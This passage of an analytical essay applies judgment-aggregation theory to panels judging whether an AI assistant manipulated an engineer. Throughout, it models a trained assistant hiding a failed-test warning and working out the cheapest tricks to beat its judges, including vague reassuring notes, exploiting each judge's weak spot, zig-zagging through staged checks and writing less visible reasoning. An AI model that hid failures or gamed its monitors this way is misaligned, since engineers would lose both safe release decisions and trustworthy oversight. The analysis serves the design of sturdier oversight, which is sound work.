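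The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that the problem affects any group that has to give reasons for its decisions, and called this general version the *discursive dilemma*. List and Pettit (2002), *Aggregating sets of judgments*, gives an example with the same pattern as the buried warning. Three people who own the company they work for consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each of them rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though a majority accepts each condition.

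The votes can also be months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to cut other spending, and its earlier decisions already bear on the answer. A manipulation panel could end up in the same position if it recorded a finding on incentive in one quarter and on intent in the next. Those findings would partly commit it to a verdict that no judge had yet considered.

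Only verdict rules that look at a single criterion are safe from this. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proves that majority voting preserves a logical constraint exactly when one can write the constraint as a set of "or" statements with at most two items each. "Intent requires an incentive" passes this test because it means "no intent, or an incentive", so if every judge respects it, the majority will too. The all-must-hold rule fails because it needs a statement with five items: no intent, or no covertness, or no harm, or no incentive, or manipulative. By the same test, every verdict rule that depends on two or more criteria can split a panel.

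### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that a large class of voting procedures, including two-thirds majority rules, fails in the same way. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate statements, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its denial. For the rule "intent and covertness", P is the finding of intent, Q is the finding of covertness, and "P and Q" is the verdict.

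The theorem assumes that each judge's answers are *complete* (the judge accepts each statement or its denial), *consistent* (never both) and *deductively closed* (the judge accepts whatever follows from the statements already accepted). It asks for a procedure that meets three conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The procedure works for every combination of such answers, however much the judges disagree.
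- **Anonymity.** If two judges swap their answers, the result stays the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's answer on a statement depends only on which judges accept that statement, and it depends on them in the same way for every statement.

No procedure that meets all three always gives the group answers that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

An example with three judges shows why. One accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. P, Q and "not both" then have two supporters each, since the second and third judges accept "not both". Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to give the same answer to statements with equally many supporters. If the group accepts all three statements, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has rejected the denial. But "P and Q" implies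 P, which the group has rejected.

The argument extends to any larger odd number of judges if we add pairs of judges, one who accepts both statements and one who accepts neither. With an even number, we can choose the judges' views so that equal numbers accept "P and Q" and its denial, so the group must accept both or neither.

Systematicity is the most open to doubt of the three conditions, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. Dropping anonymity instead doesn't help much. List reports a later theorem by Pauly and van Hees showing that this leaves only dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one fixed member's answers.

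### Ways out

Criterion voting gives up systematicity. The panel decides each criterion by majority and derives the verdict logically from the results, so the verdict always fits the findings. This requires people to agree on which questions come first, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Agreeing on this is hard for manipulation because the criteria have parts. In the test that Franklin and colleagues relay, intent has four conditions. If three judges each reject a different condition, all three vote against intent, even though a majority accepts each condition. A team that adopts criterion voting must therefore also choose whether its judges vote on whole criteria or on their conditions, and should do so before it sees any cases.

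Verdict voting gives up completeness, because the panel reaches a verdict without making findings on the criteria. In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz describe Pettit's objection that this keeps a group's reasons out of public view, so people cannot challenge them. If an assistant fails a verdict vote, its developer cannot tell from the result whether to change the layout, the wording or the reward.

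Another option is to hope that the troublesome patterns of disagreement don't occur. List describes a condition that rules them out, which is that the judges can be lined up so that, on every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of judges, the middle judge is then always in the majority, so the majority view is that judge's view and is consistent if the judge is. Judges who differ only in strictness can be lined up this way. The three judges of the buried warning can't, because each is the lone dissenter on some statement, and a lone dissenter has to stand at one of the line's two ends.

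A team could also require more than a simple majority. List explains that if the largest set of statements that contradict each other only when taken all together has *k* members, requiring any share above (*k* − 1)/*k* prevents the panel's findings from contradicting each other. Under the all-must-hold rule, the four criteria and "not manipulative" form such a set of five, so each finding needs more than four-fifths of the judges. If all five statements had that much support, fewer than a fifth of the judges would dissent from each, so at least one judge would have to accept all five and contradict themselves. On a panel of 11, a finding would take nine votes. A criterion with three to eight votes would be undecided, and the team would again have to choose how to treat undetermined cases.

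Distance-based procedures choose the consistent set of answers that differs least from the judges' answers in total. For the buried warning, accepting all four criteria and the verdict "manipulative" differs from each judge on two answers, for a total of six. Adopting judge A's answers differs from judge B's on two and from judge C's on two, for a total of four. Adopting B's or C's answers also gives a total of four, and no consistent set has a lower total. The procedure therefore returns the verdict "not manipulative" but leaves a three-way tie over which criterion failed, which accurately reflects the panel's answers but is of little use to a developer.

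Finally, a team can name a chief judge who decides whenever the two votes split. This gives up anonymity only in those cases, and it may be sensible when the chief judge is a person and the others are models.

### Which procedure is right more often

If there is a fact about whether an assistant manipulated someone, we can compare the two procedures by how often each gives the correct verdict. Bovens and Rabinowicz make this comparison for a university department voting on whether to give a candidate tenure, which requires both good teaching and good research. They assume that each voter judges each quality correctly with the same probability, above one half, and that all errors are independent.

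A verdict can be right for the wrong reasons. For example, if tenure requires both good research and good teaching, a candidate who is good only at research should be denied. A voter who misjudges both qualities still correctly votes against tenure. Criterion voting is always better than voting directly on the verdict at being right for the right reasons, because if most voters judge both qualities correctly, then most judge each one correctly, but the reverse need not hold.

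Criterion voting is also usually more accurate when all correct results are counted. Verdict voting does better when there are few voters, when they are not very accurate, and when few candidates deserve tenure. For example, suppose the model has three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time about each of two qualities, and one candidate in five has each quality, independently. Verdict voting is then right about 88 percent of the time and criterion voting about 82 percent. But only 4 percent of the candidates deserve tenure, so a department that rejected everyone would be right 96 percent of the time. In such cases verdict voting scores well mostly because it rejects more candidates.

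Counting misses and false alarms separately avoids this. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, do so for a rule with two criteria, and measure false alarms on the harder cases, where one of the two criteria really holds. With 11 judges who are each right 75 percent of the time on each criterion, they find:

| | True cases flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion voting | 93% | 3.3% |
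| Verdict voting | 66% | 0.8% |

The gap is much larger with more criteria. The next table applies the same model to the rule that all four criteria must hold, with judges who are right 80 percent of the time on each one. A near miss is a behaviour that meets exactly three.

| Judges | True cases flagged, criterion voting | True cases flagged, verdict voting | Near misses flagged, criterion voting | Near misses flagged, verdict voting |
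|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 64% | 37% | 7% | 3% |
| 11 | 95% | 27% | 1.1% | 0.03% |

Under verdict voting, if each judge is right 80 percent of the time on each of four criteria, adding judges makes the panel worse at catching manipulation. A single judge accepts all four criteria in a true case with probability 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. Since this is below one half, a majority will probably miss the manipulation, and a larger panel is more likely to miss it. For adding judges to help, each must be right more than 84 percent of the time on each of four criteria, or 71 percent on each of two. Drawing on List's *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), Alabert and Farré show that when both of two criteria hold, the probability that the two procedures disagree approaches 1 as the panel grows if accuracy is below the 71 percent threshold,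 and approaches 0 if it is above.

Verdict voting can still be the right choice when false alarms are bad enough. For the panel of 11 with 75 percent accuracy, criterion voting is better in Alabert and Farré's figures until the false alarm rate counts about 11 times as much as the miss rate. That weight should reflect how common honest cases are as well as how bad each error is. Suppose the rule is "intent and covertness", and the panel reads 980 open arguments for release, which have intent but no covertness, and 20 summaries that have both. Criterion voting wrongly flags about 32 open arguments and misses one manipulative summary, while verdict voting wrongly flags about 8 and misses 7. Here criterion voting is better only if a miss is at least four and a half times as bad as a false alarm. The engineer who regards a missed warning as nine times as bad as an unnecessary review should use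 criterion voting, while a regulator with the opposite priorities should use verdict voting.

Alabert and Farré also propose a compromise in which the panel convicts if, for each criterion, the judges who accept all the criteria outnumber those who reject that one. This rule convicts less often than criterion voting and more often than verdict voting. It would clear the buried warning, because no judge accepts all four criteria and three of the criteria each have one opponent.

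All these figures assume that the judges err independently, which is doubtful for language models, given the shared errors that Rao and Callison-Burch found. If every judge on a panel makes the same mistakes, both procedures give the same result as a single judge, and the table's first row applies regardless of the number of judges. A team can test both procedures on its own judges with little extra work. It can have several models score the four criteria on a sample of cases that people have already judged, then compute the results of both procedures from the same scores.

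### Judges who vote strategically

Criterion voting gives judges a reason to misreport. In the buried warning case, judge A thinks the assistant did nothing manipulative but knows that honest votes will lead to a conviction. If A also votes against covertness, contrary to A's real view, that criterion loses by two votes to one and the panel clears the assistant. Judges B and C could each do something similar.

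List reports that he and Franz Dietrich proved a general result: a procedure is immune to this kind of manipulation exactly when it meets two conditions. The outcome for each statement must depend only on the votes on that statement, and extra support for a statement must never cause it to lose. Criterion voting breaks the first condition because votes on covertness affect the verdict. Verdict voting meets both, so a judge who cares only about the verdict gains nothing by voting insincerely.

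In *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014) show that finding a successful manipulation of criterion voting is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. They caution against relying on such results for protection in practice. With four criteria, a judge has only 16 possible sets of answers and can try them all.

A language model may have no stake in the verdict, but the halo effect can still change the panel's result in the same way. A judge whose overall impression is "not manipulative" may reject several criteria instead of one. If all three judges in the buried warning case did this, every criterion would be voted down, and criterion voting would give the same result as verdict voting. Separate requests for each criterion also help with this, especially if they don't mention the verdict rule. A team can also give each criterion its own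 set of judges, so that no judge has a verdict to protect, but verdict voting is then impossible because nobody has assessed all four criteria.

### Averaging scores instead of counting votes

When judges give scores from 0 to 1, a team can average them instead of counting votes. It can either average the judges' scores on each criterion and then apply the rule, or apply the rule to each judge's scores and then average the results. The order doesn't matter with a weighted score, because both calculations add up the same products of weights and scores, but it does matter with other rules.

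Suppose each of the three judges of the buried warning gives 0.2 to the criterion they reject and 0.8 to the other three. The averages across judges are then 0.6 for intent, covertness and harm, and 0.8 for incentive.

| Rule | Average the judges first | Apply the rule first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lowest score | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Product | 0.17 | 0.10 |

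With a threshold of 0.5, taking the lowest score gives "manipulative" if the team averages the judges first and "not manipulative" if it applies the rule to each judge's scores first. This is the doctrinal paradox again, in numerical form. Averaging first never gives a lower result for the lowest score or the geometric mean, because one judge's low score on a criterion can be offset by other judges' higher scores. For the highest score, averaging first never gives a higher result.

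If the verdict is the product of the four scores, averaging across judges before multiplying can give a higher or lower result than averaging afterward. For example, if one judge gives 1 to everything and another gives 0 to everything, the average of their products is 0.5, but the product of their averages is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. Both judges believe that the four criteria are either all met or all unmet, and averaging each criterion separately discards that belief.

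If the scores express probabilities, the team should ask each judge for the joint probability that all the required criteria hold, and average those numbers. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) note in *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* that averaged degrees of belief can break a logical rule that every judge obeys. But List explains that if each judge's probabilities are coherent, including the joint probability, a weighted average of them is coherent too. In the buried warning case, judges who treat the criteria as independent would each report 0.10, so the panel's average would also be 0.10. Multiplying the panel's average scores for the separate criteria would instead give 0.17.

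Even with a weighted score, taking a majority vote and averaging the judges' scores can give different verdicts. Suppose the threshold for "manipulative" is 0.5 and three judges reach overall scores of 0.52, 0.52 and 0.30. The majority verdict is "manipulative", but the average is only 0.45. With scores of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.90, the majority verdict is "not manipulative", but the average is 0.62. Voting is equivalent to comparing the middle score with the threshold, so it ignores how far away the other scores are. Averaging takes those distances into account, but one judge's extreme score can then decide the verdict.

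### A panel as a target for an optimizer

When all four criteria must hold, verdict voting is more lenient than criterion voting. If a majority of judges call a behaviour manipulative, each of them accepts all four criteria, so each criterion also has majority support, and criterion voting gives the same verdict. Alabert and Farré prove this for two criteria, and the same argument works for four. But as the buried warning shows, criterion voting can find a behaviour manipulative when verdict voting does not, if the judges reject different criteria.

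To avoid a manipulation verdict from a panel of three, an assistant must get at least two judges to each reject a criterion. Under verdict voting, the two can reject different criteria, so the assistant can exploit a different weakness in each judge, while criterion voting requires them to reject the same one.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose each judge has one weak spot: judge A accepts excuses about layout, judge B accepts a vague note that "full results follow", and judge C accepts a reassuring remark about later tests. Exploiting a weak spot reduces the assistant's reward by 1 unit, and tricking a judge into rejecting any other criterion reduces it by 4. The assistant could also report the failed test on the first page. That reduces its reward by 3 units, because it makes approval less likely, but it removes the covertness, and all three judges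 recognize this.

| | Cheapest trick | Honest report | What the optimizer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict voting | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 | Two tricks |
| Criterion voting | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 | Honest report |

The escape cost is 2 under verdict voting and 3 under criterion voting, and only criterion voting makes honesty the easiest way to avoid a manipulation verdict. The example assumes that the judges have different weaknesses. If all three accepted excuses about layout, a single trick would defeat the whole panel under both procedures, so a panel of near-identical models adds little protection. When the assistant really changes its behaviour, the judges' decisions tend to change on the same criterion, and the choice of procedure no longer matters.

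Under the any-is-enough rule, verdict voting has the advantage instead. If a majority of judges finds that a behaviour meets a given criterion, each of those judges calls it manipulative, so verdict voting catches everything that criterion voting does and more. A team using that rule should have its judges vote on verdicts.

Under a count rule, either criterion voting or verdict voting can be the stricter procedure. Suppose a behaviour must meet three of the four criteria, and one judge accepts intent and covertness, another covertness and harm, and the third intent and harm. No judge accepts three criteria, but intent, covertness and harm each win a majority, so only criterion voting flags the behaviour. Now suppose one judge accepts everything except incentive, another accepts everything except intent, and the third accepts nothing. Two judges call the behaviour manipulative, but only covertness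 and harm win majorities, so only verdict voting flags it. An optimizer can find gaps in either procedure. A team could close these gaps by penalizing whatever either procedure flags, but this would also produce more false alarms.

An optimizer can also evade an average more easily than a median by fooling a single judge. If three judges each give a behaviour an overall score of 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5, a phrase that drops one judge's score to 0.2 lowers the average to 0.47, below the threshold. The median stays at 0.6 until the optimizer fools a second judge.

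## Where an optimizer goes under each rule

An assistant can avoid a manipulation verdict without fooling any judge, by changing its behavior until the rule permits it. Training pushes it towards the change that achieves this while giving up the least. To predict that change, we need to know the shape of the permitted region (the set of score combinations that the rule classifies as "not manipulative") and what the assistant must give up to reach it.

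### The permitted regions

Each behaviour has four scores between 0 and 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a four-dimensional cube. Splitting each side at the 0.5 threshold gives 16 equal smaller cubes, one for each set of criteria that reach the threshold. The all-must-hold rule flags only the cube where all four scores reach it. The any-is-enough rule flags every cube except the one where none do. The three-of-four rule flags five of the 16.

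The plain average has a sloping boundary, where the four scores add up to 2, and it permits exactly half of the large cube. The geometric mean has a curved boundary, where the four scores multiply to 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. It permits about 70 percent of the cube, almost the same share as the three-of-four rule, but the two rules permit different sets of behaviours. These percentages describe possible combinations of scores, and real behaviours may cluster in a small part of the cube.

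### What it costs to escape

The escape cost is the least reward that an optimizer must give up to move a behaviour into the permitted region. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) applies the same idea to spam filters and similar detectors. It calls this quantity the minimal adversarial cost and assigns a weight to changes in each feature of a message.

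Suppose that to lower a score by a full point, the assistant must give up 1 unit of reward for intent, 3 for harm, 4 for covertness and 8 for incentive. These numbers are invented, but their order has a reason. Lowering intent loses the least reward because the assistant can blur the pattern by footnoting a few trivial failures too. Lowering harm loses more because fewer faulty releases means fewer approvals. Lowering covertness loses still more because an engineer who sees a failed test will often refuse approval. Incentive comes from the training setup, so the assistant can lower it only by switching to conduct that training rewarded less.

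The buried warning starts above every threshold. Bringing each score just below 0.5 costs:

| Criterion | Score | Drop needed | Price per point | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Harm | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Covertness | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Incentive | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 |

Under the all-must-hold rule, one low score is enough to avoid a manipulation verdict, so the assistant lowers intent for 0.2. Under three-of-four, it must lower two scores and chooses intent and harm, for 0.5. Under any-is-enough, it must lower all four, for 4.5.

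For the geometric mean, the product of the four scores must fall from 0.302 to below 0.0625. If only intent changes, intent must fall below 0.0625 ÷ (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.145. That is a drop of about 0.56, which costs about 0.56 at a price of 1 per unit. Lowering harm alone would cost 1.43, and lowering either of the other two scores alone would cost more.

Under the plain average, the sum of the scores must fall from 3.0 to below 2.0. The assistant lowers intent to 0, which removes 0.7 points and takes 0.7 units. It then turns to harm, the criterion that needs the next fewest units per point. Removing the other 0.3 points there takes 0.9 units, for a total of 1.6.

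| Rule | Share of the cube permitted | Escape cost | Intent | Covertness | Harm | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-must-hold | 94% | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Three-of-four | 69% | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.8 |
| Geometric mean | 70% | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Plain average | 50% | 1.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Any-is-enough | 6% | 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

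The last four columns give the scores after the escape, where 0.49 means "just under 0.5". Under the first four rules, covertness is still 0.9, so the engineer still does not know that the warning's placement is steering the decision. Under all-must-hold, the only difference is that some trivial failures now share the last page with the serious one. Under three-of-four, the assistant also stops burying the faults that a later check is least likely to catch. Under the geometric mean, it footnotes so many trivial failures that hardly any pattern remains. Under the plain average, it footnotes every failure out of fixed habit, except the most dangerous ones, which it reports properly.

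Nelson and colleagues prove a result that explains why changing a single score is often enough to escape the flagged region. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If the total effort is the sum of the effort for each separate change, then one of the ways out of a convex region that takes the least effort changes only one feature. This is because any change to several features is a weighted average of single-feature changes that each take the same total effort. If all of those single-feature changes end inside the flagged region, so does their average. The flagged regions of the all-must-hold rule, the geometric mean and the plain average are all convex. Under the plain average, however, the assistant's intent score can reach its minimum of 0 before the assistant leaves the flagged region.

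Changing how hard each score is to lower changes how hard each rule is to escape, but part of the rules' order stays the same. A rule that flags everything another rule flags can never be easier to escape than that rule. The all-must-hold rule is therefore never harder to escape than the geometric mean, which is never harder than the plain average, which is never harder than any-is-enough. Only the place of three-of-four relative to the two means depends on how hard each score is to lower.

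A rule that is hard to escape also helps only if the penalty for a manipulation verdict is larger than the loss from escaping it. If the assistant loses 4 units from a verdict and 4.5 from escaping it, it does better by accepting the penalty and continuing to bury warnings. The rest of the discussion assumes a penalty of 10.

### One low score frees the other three

Under the all-must-hold rule, once intent is at 0.49, the other three scores can rise to 1 without changing the verdict. At that intent score, a half-hidden delay gets the same verdict as a perfectly hidden fault that is certain to do serious damage.

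When a definition requires every criterion to be met, adding a fifth can make it easier to escape but never harder, because an optimizer only has to fail the easiest one. If a drafter adds "and the system acted repeatedly" to make the definition more precise, the optimizer can also avoid the verdict by acting only once.

The rule resists optimization only if every one of its criteria is hard to lower. Intent might be much harder to disguise than assumed here, but even if lowering the intent score took 50 units of effort per point, the assistant would lower the harm score instead, which takes 0.3.

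### A weighted score sets exchange rates

Under a plain average, lowering intent by a tenth of a point reduces the result as much as lowering covertness by a tenth. Lowering intent costs the assistant a quarter as much, so it lowers intent and leaves covertness alone. This accounts for the whole difference in cost between the plain average and any-is-enough in the example. Under both rules, the assistant must remove 1.0 point in total from the buried warning's scores. Under the average, it can choose which scores to lower, at a cost of 1.6. Any-is-enough fixes the reduction for each criterion, which raises the cost to 4.5.

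The geometric mean also allows such trades, although a high score cannot make up for a zero. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, points out that the logarithm of a geometric mean is an average of logarithms. The exchange rates are therefore between percentages instead of points. Halving intent has the same effect as halving covertness, but for the buried warning, halving intent means lowering it by 0.35 points, while halving covertness means lowering it by 1.8.

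A designer who knew the prices could remove the cheap option by making the weights proportional to them: 1/16 for intent, 3/16 for harm, 4/16 for covertness and 8/16 for incentive. The buried warning then scores

(1 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.8) ÷ 16 = 12.5 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.78

To get below 0.5, the assistant must bring the 12.5 below 8. It loses one unit of reward for each unit of reduction, whichever score it lowers, so the escape cost is 4.5, the same as under any-is-enough. No other weights can raise the escape cost for this behaviour, because lowering all four scores to just under 0.5 brings any weighted average below 0.5. These weights also permit the plain argument, which scores 7.9 ÷ 16, or 0.494.

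The result is fragile, though. If the honest assistant argued a little harder and its intent score rose from 0.8 to 0.9, its combined score would reach 0.5 and the rule would flag it. The weights also work only while the effort needed to lower each score stays the same. Suppose training finds a way of writing that makes omissions look open, and the effort needed to lower covertness drops from 4 units per point to 1. The assistant being trained can then lower covertness to 0 with 0.9 units of effort and escape the flag with another 0.9 units spent on the other scores, so the total effort falls from 4.5 to 1.8. Under any-is-enough it falls only to 3.3. An optimizer constantly searches for such reductions, and the designer usually learns of them afterwards.

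### Any-is-enough blocks trades but flags honest persuasion

Under the any-is-enough rule, a low score on one criterion can't offset a high score on another. But the rule flags the open argument, which most engineers would prefer, and permits a behaviour that scores 0.49 on every criterion, such as mentioning a failure halfway through a summary in vague words chosen partly to avoid alarm.

This does more damage in training than it would in a report. If the buried warning and the plain argument get the same penalty, the penalty does nothing to encourage honesty, and training will favour whichever earned more reward before the penalty. In the example, that is likely to be the buried warning, because an engineer who doesn't know about the failed test is more likely to approve the release.

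### Why advice about quality reverses for prohibitions

People who design tests of quality often advise against averages and in favour of requiring every standard. That can sound like support for the all-must-hold rule, but it supports the opposite rule. If something is good only when it meets every standard, then it is bad as soon as it fails one. In symbols, "not (A and B)" is the same as "not A, or not B". The following table restates each rule for "manipulative" as a rule for "acceptable":

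| Manipulative if | Acceptable if |
|---|---|
| All four scores are high | At least one score is low |
| At least three are high | At least two are low |
| At least two are high | At least three are low |
| At least one is high | All four scores are low |

Prost proposes a network on which anyone can publish research and the software ranks authors by several signals of trust. Each author is ranked by their lowest signal, which makes it hard to cheat because buying fake endorsements doesn't help an author whose lowest signal is a different one. Prost's signals measure good qualities, so applying the same rule to manipulation means converting each of the four manipulation scores to an "acceptability" score, which is 1 minus the original. The lowest acceptability score is then 1 minus the highest manipulation score, so Prost's argument for the minimum is an argument for any-is-enough.

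Prost also proves a general version of the calculation with weights, in a model where each trick has constant effects and costs. A weighted sum resists gaming in this model only if its weights suit the available tricks, so its designer has to know those effects and costs. The minimum doesn't require that knowledge. As long as some suitable set of weights exists, it limits the gain from gaming to the gap between the author's best and worst honest signals.

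Prost also shows that if the lowest signal sets the rank, an author whose signals are all equal gains nothing from raising only some of them. With a weighted sum, every partial success helps, so an attacker can learn by trial and error. The same holds for an assistant whose penalty is graded instead of yes-or-no. If the penalty depends on the highest score, blurring intent does nothing while covertness is at 0.9, but if it depends on the average, even a little blurring lowers the penalty.

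Simulations by Prost show a benefit and a drawback of using the minimum. Under the minimum, an account that added 20 generated papers or 20 bought or traded endorsements lost between 15 and 62 percentile points, though adding only five generated papers still raised an account by 1 to 3 points. Under the plain mean, a network of fake identities raised a newcomer by as much as 42 points. But the minimum ranked honest authors less accurately, with a correlation of 0.51 with their true quality, against 0.62 for the mean. The system's screens for cheating also sent 9.5 percent of honest authors with unusual habits to a human examiner, compared with 3.5 percent of typical ones. Flagging the plain argument is the same kind of error, because more honest behaviour fails when there are more ways to fail. The simulations used synthetic data, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but don't predict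 its size in a real network.

The reversal also applies to the geometric mean. The plain argument's manipulation scores have a geometric mean of 0.28, well below the threshold. Its acceptability scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have a geometric mean of 0.42, so it fails a rule that requires 0.5 for "acceptable". The plain average gives the same verdict either way, because averaging 1 minus each score gives 1 minus the average.

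### Coalition rules as a compromise

To avoid a manipulation verdict under a rule based on sufficient coalitions, the assistant must bring at least one score in every coalition below its threshold. All the rules in the next table permit the plain argument.

| A behaviour is manipulative if it has | Scores the assistant lowers | Escape cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and covertness | Intent | 0.2 |
| Harm, with intent or covertness | Harm | 0.3 |
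| Intent and covertness, or harm and incentive | Intent and harm | 0.5 |
| Covertness and any other criterion, or all three others | Intent and covertness | 1.8 |
| Intent or incentive, and covertness or harm | Covertness and harm | 1.9 |

The most common philosophical definition, which requires both intent and covertness, is as easy to escape as the all-must-hold rule. The approximate version of the EU ban, in the second row, is only slightly harder to escape.

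With every threshold at 0.5, no coalition rule that permits the plain argument has an escape cost above 1.9. The plain argument reaches only the intent and incentive thresholds, so a coalition rule that permits it must also permit any other behaviour that reaches only those two. The assistant can turn the buried warning into such a behaviour by lowering covertness and harm below their thresholds. These changes add 1.6 and 0.3 to the escape cost, for a total of 1.9.

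The rule in the last row reaches this limit, and it seems the best compromise in the example. After escaping it, the assistant still wants the release approved and has every incentive to get it approved, but covertness and harm are both below 0.5. The failure might now appear in the main text, described too mildly. Any-is-enough reduces covertness and harm by the same amount. The other 2.6 units of its escape cost go toward lowering intent and incentive, which does little for the engineer if the influence is open and harmless.

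One objection to this compromise is that it flags the hidden harmless nudge, which some people would rather permit. Another is that it depends on incentive being hard to lower. If the assistant could bring intent and incentive below their thresholds for a combined total of less than 1.9, it would do that and leave the warning as hidden and harmful as before. A developer can reduce this risk by scoring incentive from the training setup, which the assistant does not control, rather than from the assistant's messages.

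### Lower scores without better behaviour

So far, a lower covertness score has meant that the engineer really sees more. But an optimizer responds to the score, and changing how the judge scores the behaviour may be easier than changing the behaviour itself.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study this with a student who faces a test and homework. In one version, an hour of cheating adds 3 units to the test result, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to both. Studying is the slower way to improve either result, but matching an hour of it on both would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying. A teacher who balances the two results well can therefore make studying the best use of the student's time. If an hour of studying added only 1 unit to each, 20 minutes of cheating and 20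 of copying would match it, and no grading scheme that rewards higher results could get the student to study at all.

The assistant's choice has the same structure. Suppose it can give up 1 unit of reward to add a vague note that full results follow, which brings the judge's covertness score below the threshold without telling the engineer anything. For another unit, it can add a reassuring remark about later tests that does the same for the harm score. Moving the failure to the front page loses 1.5 units and actually lowers both covertness and harm. If a rule requires covertness and harm together, one trick is enough to avoid the verdict, and the assistant loses less reward than it would by being honest. Under "intent or incentive, and covertness or harm", it would need both tricks and lose 2 units, so it would do better with the honest change. If each trick lost only 0.5 units, the assistant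 would do better with tricks under both rules.

A further argument for rules that make an optimizer lower several scores is that honest changes tend to improve several things at once, while a trick often improves only one. However, Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that whenever a rule that rewards better results can bring about the intended effort, some weighted sum can too. A weighted sum may therefore still work, but finding the right weights requires knowing what each trick does.

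One trick can also lower every score. A careless, friendly tone might lead a judge to read the whole summary as honest confusion, which lowers the intent, covertness and harm scores together. Prost shows that even the minimum fails when some mix of tricks improves every signal by enough to outweigh the effort. Fixing this takes better evidence rather than a better combining rule. Prost recommends pairing signals so that the trick that improves one makes another worse. For example, authors who cite each other in a ring gain citations, but the pattern looks suspiciously reciprocal. A company could pair a judge that reads the summary with a short quiz for the engineer about which tests failed. A vague summary may satisfy the judge, but it will not help the engineer answer the quiz.

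Prost adds that a missing score may be left out only if no trick can make it go missing. The intent score may not meet this condition. If judges infer intent from an assistant's written reasoning, training can produce an assistant that writes less reasoning.

### Checks made one after another

Many organizations check a document in stages, with a different test at each stage. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) shows that testing in stages can make a set of tests easier to pass, because someone who has passed one test no longer has to satisfy it while preparing for the next.

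In the paper's example, a candidate has two features, *x* and *y*, both starting at 0. The effort of changing them equals the distance moved. The first test requires 4*y* − 3*x* ≥ 1, and the second requires *x* ≥ 1.

- To pass both tests at once, the candidate must move to a point that satisfies both. The nearest is (1, 1), at a distance of √2, or about 1.41.
- To pass them in turn, the candidate can first move to (0, ¼), which costs 0.25 and passes the first test exactly. Moving on to (1, ¼) costs 1 and passes the second. The total is 1.25.

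The candidate ends at a point that fails the first test, since 4 × ¼ − 3 × 1 = −2, but nobody repeats that test. Cohen and colleagues call this kind of path a zig-zag. Their formula for the path that takes the least effort gives 1.24, so the path above is not quite the best.

A candidate who takes the tests in turn never has to move farther than one who must pass them all at once, because they could move once to a point that passes every test and stay there. The difference in distance has no upper limit. For example, take the tests *x*/300 + *y* ≥ 1 and *x*/300 − *y* ≥ 1. Adding them shows that *x* must be at least 300 to pass both at once. A candidate who starts at (0, 0) and takes them in turn can move to (0, 1) and then to (0, −1), a total distance of 3.

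Zig-zagging helps an optimizer only when moving closer to passing one test can move it further from passing another. For two straight-line tests on two features, it doesn't help if the region that passes both has a corner of at least 90 degrees. In the first example, the corner is only about 53 degrees. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with any number of features, zig-zagging never helps if raising a feature can never turn a pass into a fail on any test.

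If the assistant could adjust the four scores directly, it would gain nothing by revising to pass each check in turn, because each check requires one score to be low and lowering another does no harm. But the assistant chooses words and layout, and a choice that helps it pass one check can make it fail another. Suppose one check requires any failed test to appear on page one, and a later check requires page one to be short. The assistant could pass the first check with a crowded page, then cut the failed test to pass the second. The simplest remedy is to apply every check to the final version, so that the assistant has to write a short page that includes the failure.

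Where that is impossible, Cohen and colleagues propose making every test stricter by the largest total amount a candidate could shift their features. No unqualified candidate can then pass, whether the tests are given all at once or one at a time. Under mild conditions on the tests, no other set of linear tests that keeps out every unqualified candidate accepts more qualified ones. With these stricter tests, sequential screening is the better choice, because qualified candidates also have to adjust their features to pass, and doing so in stages is easier for them.

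If cosmetic changes can lower the assistant's scores by up to 0.2 in total, this defence would lower each threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. Under the rule "intent or incentive, and covertness or harm", the escape cost for the buried warning then rises from 1.9 to 3.3 (0.6 × 4 for covertness and 0.3 × 3 for harm). The rule still permits the plain argument, which scores only 0.1 on covertness and harm. But lower thresholds cause more false alarms when the judge is unreliable, and the defence works only if the team knows how much the assistant can disguise.

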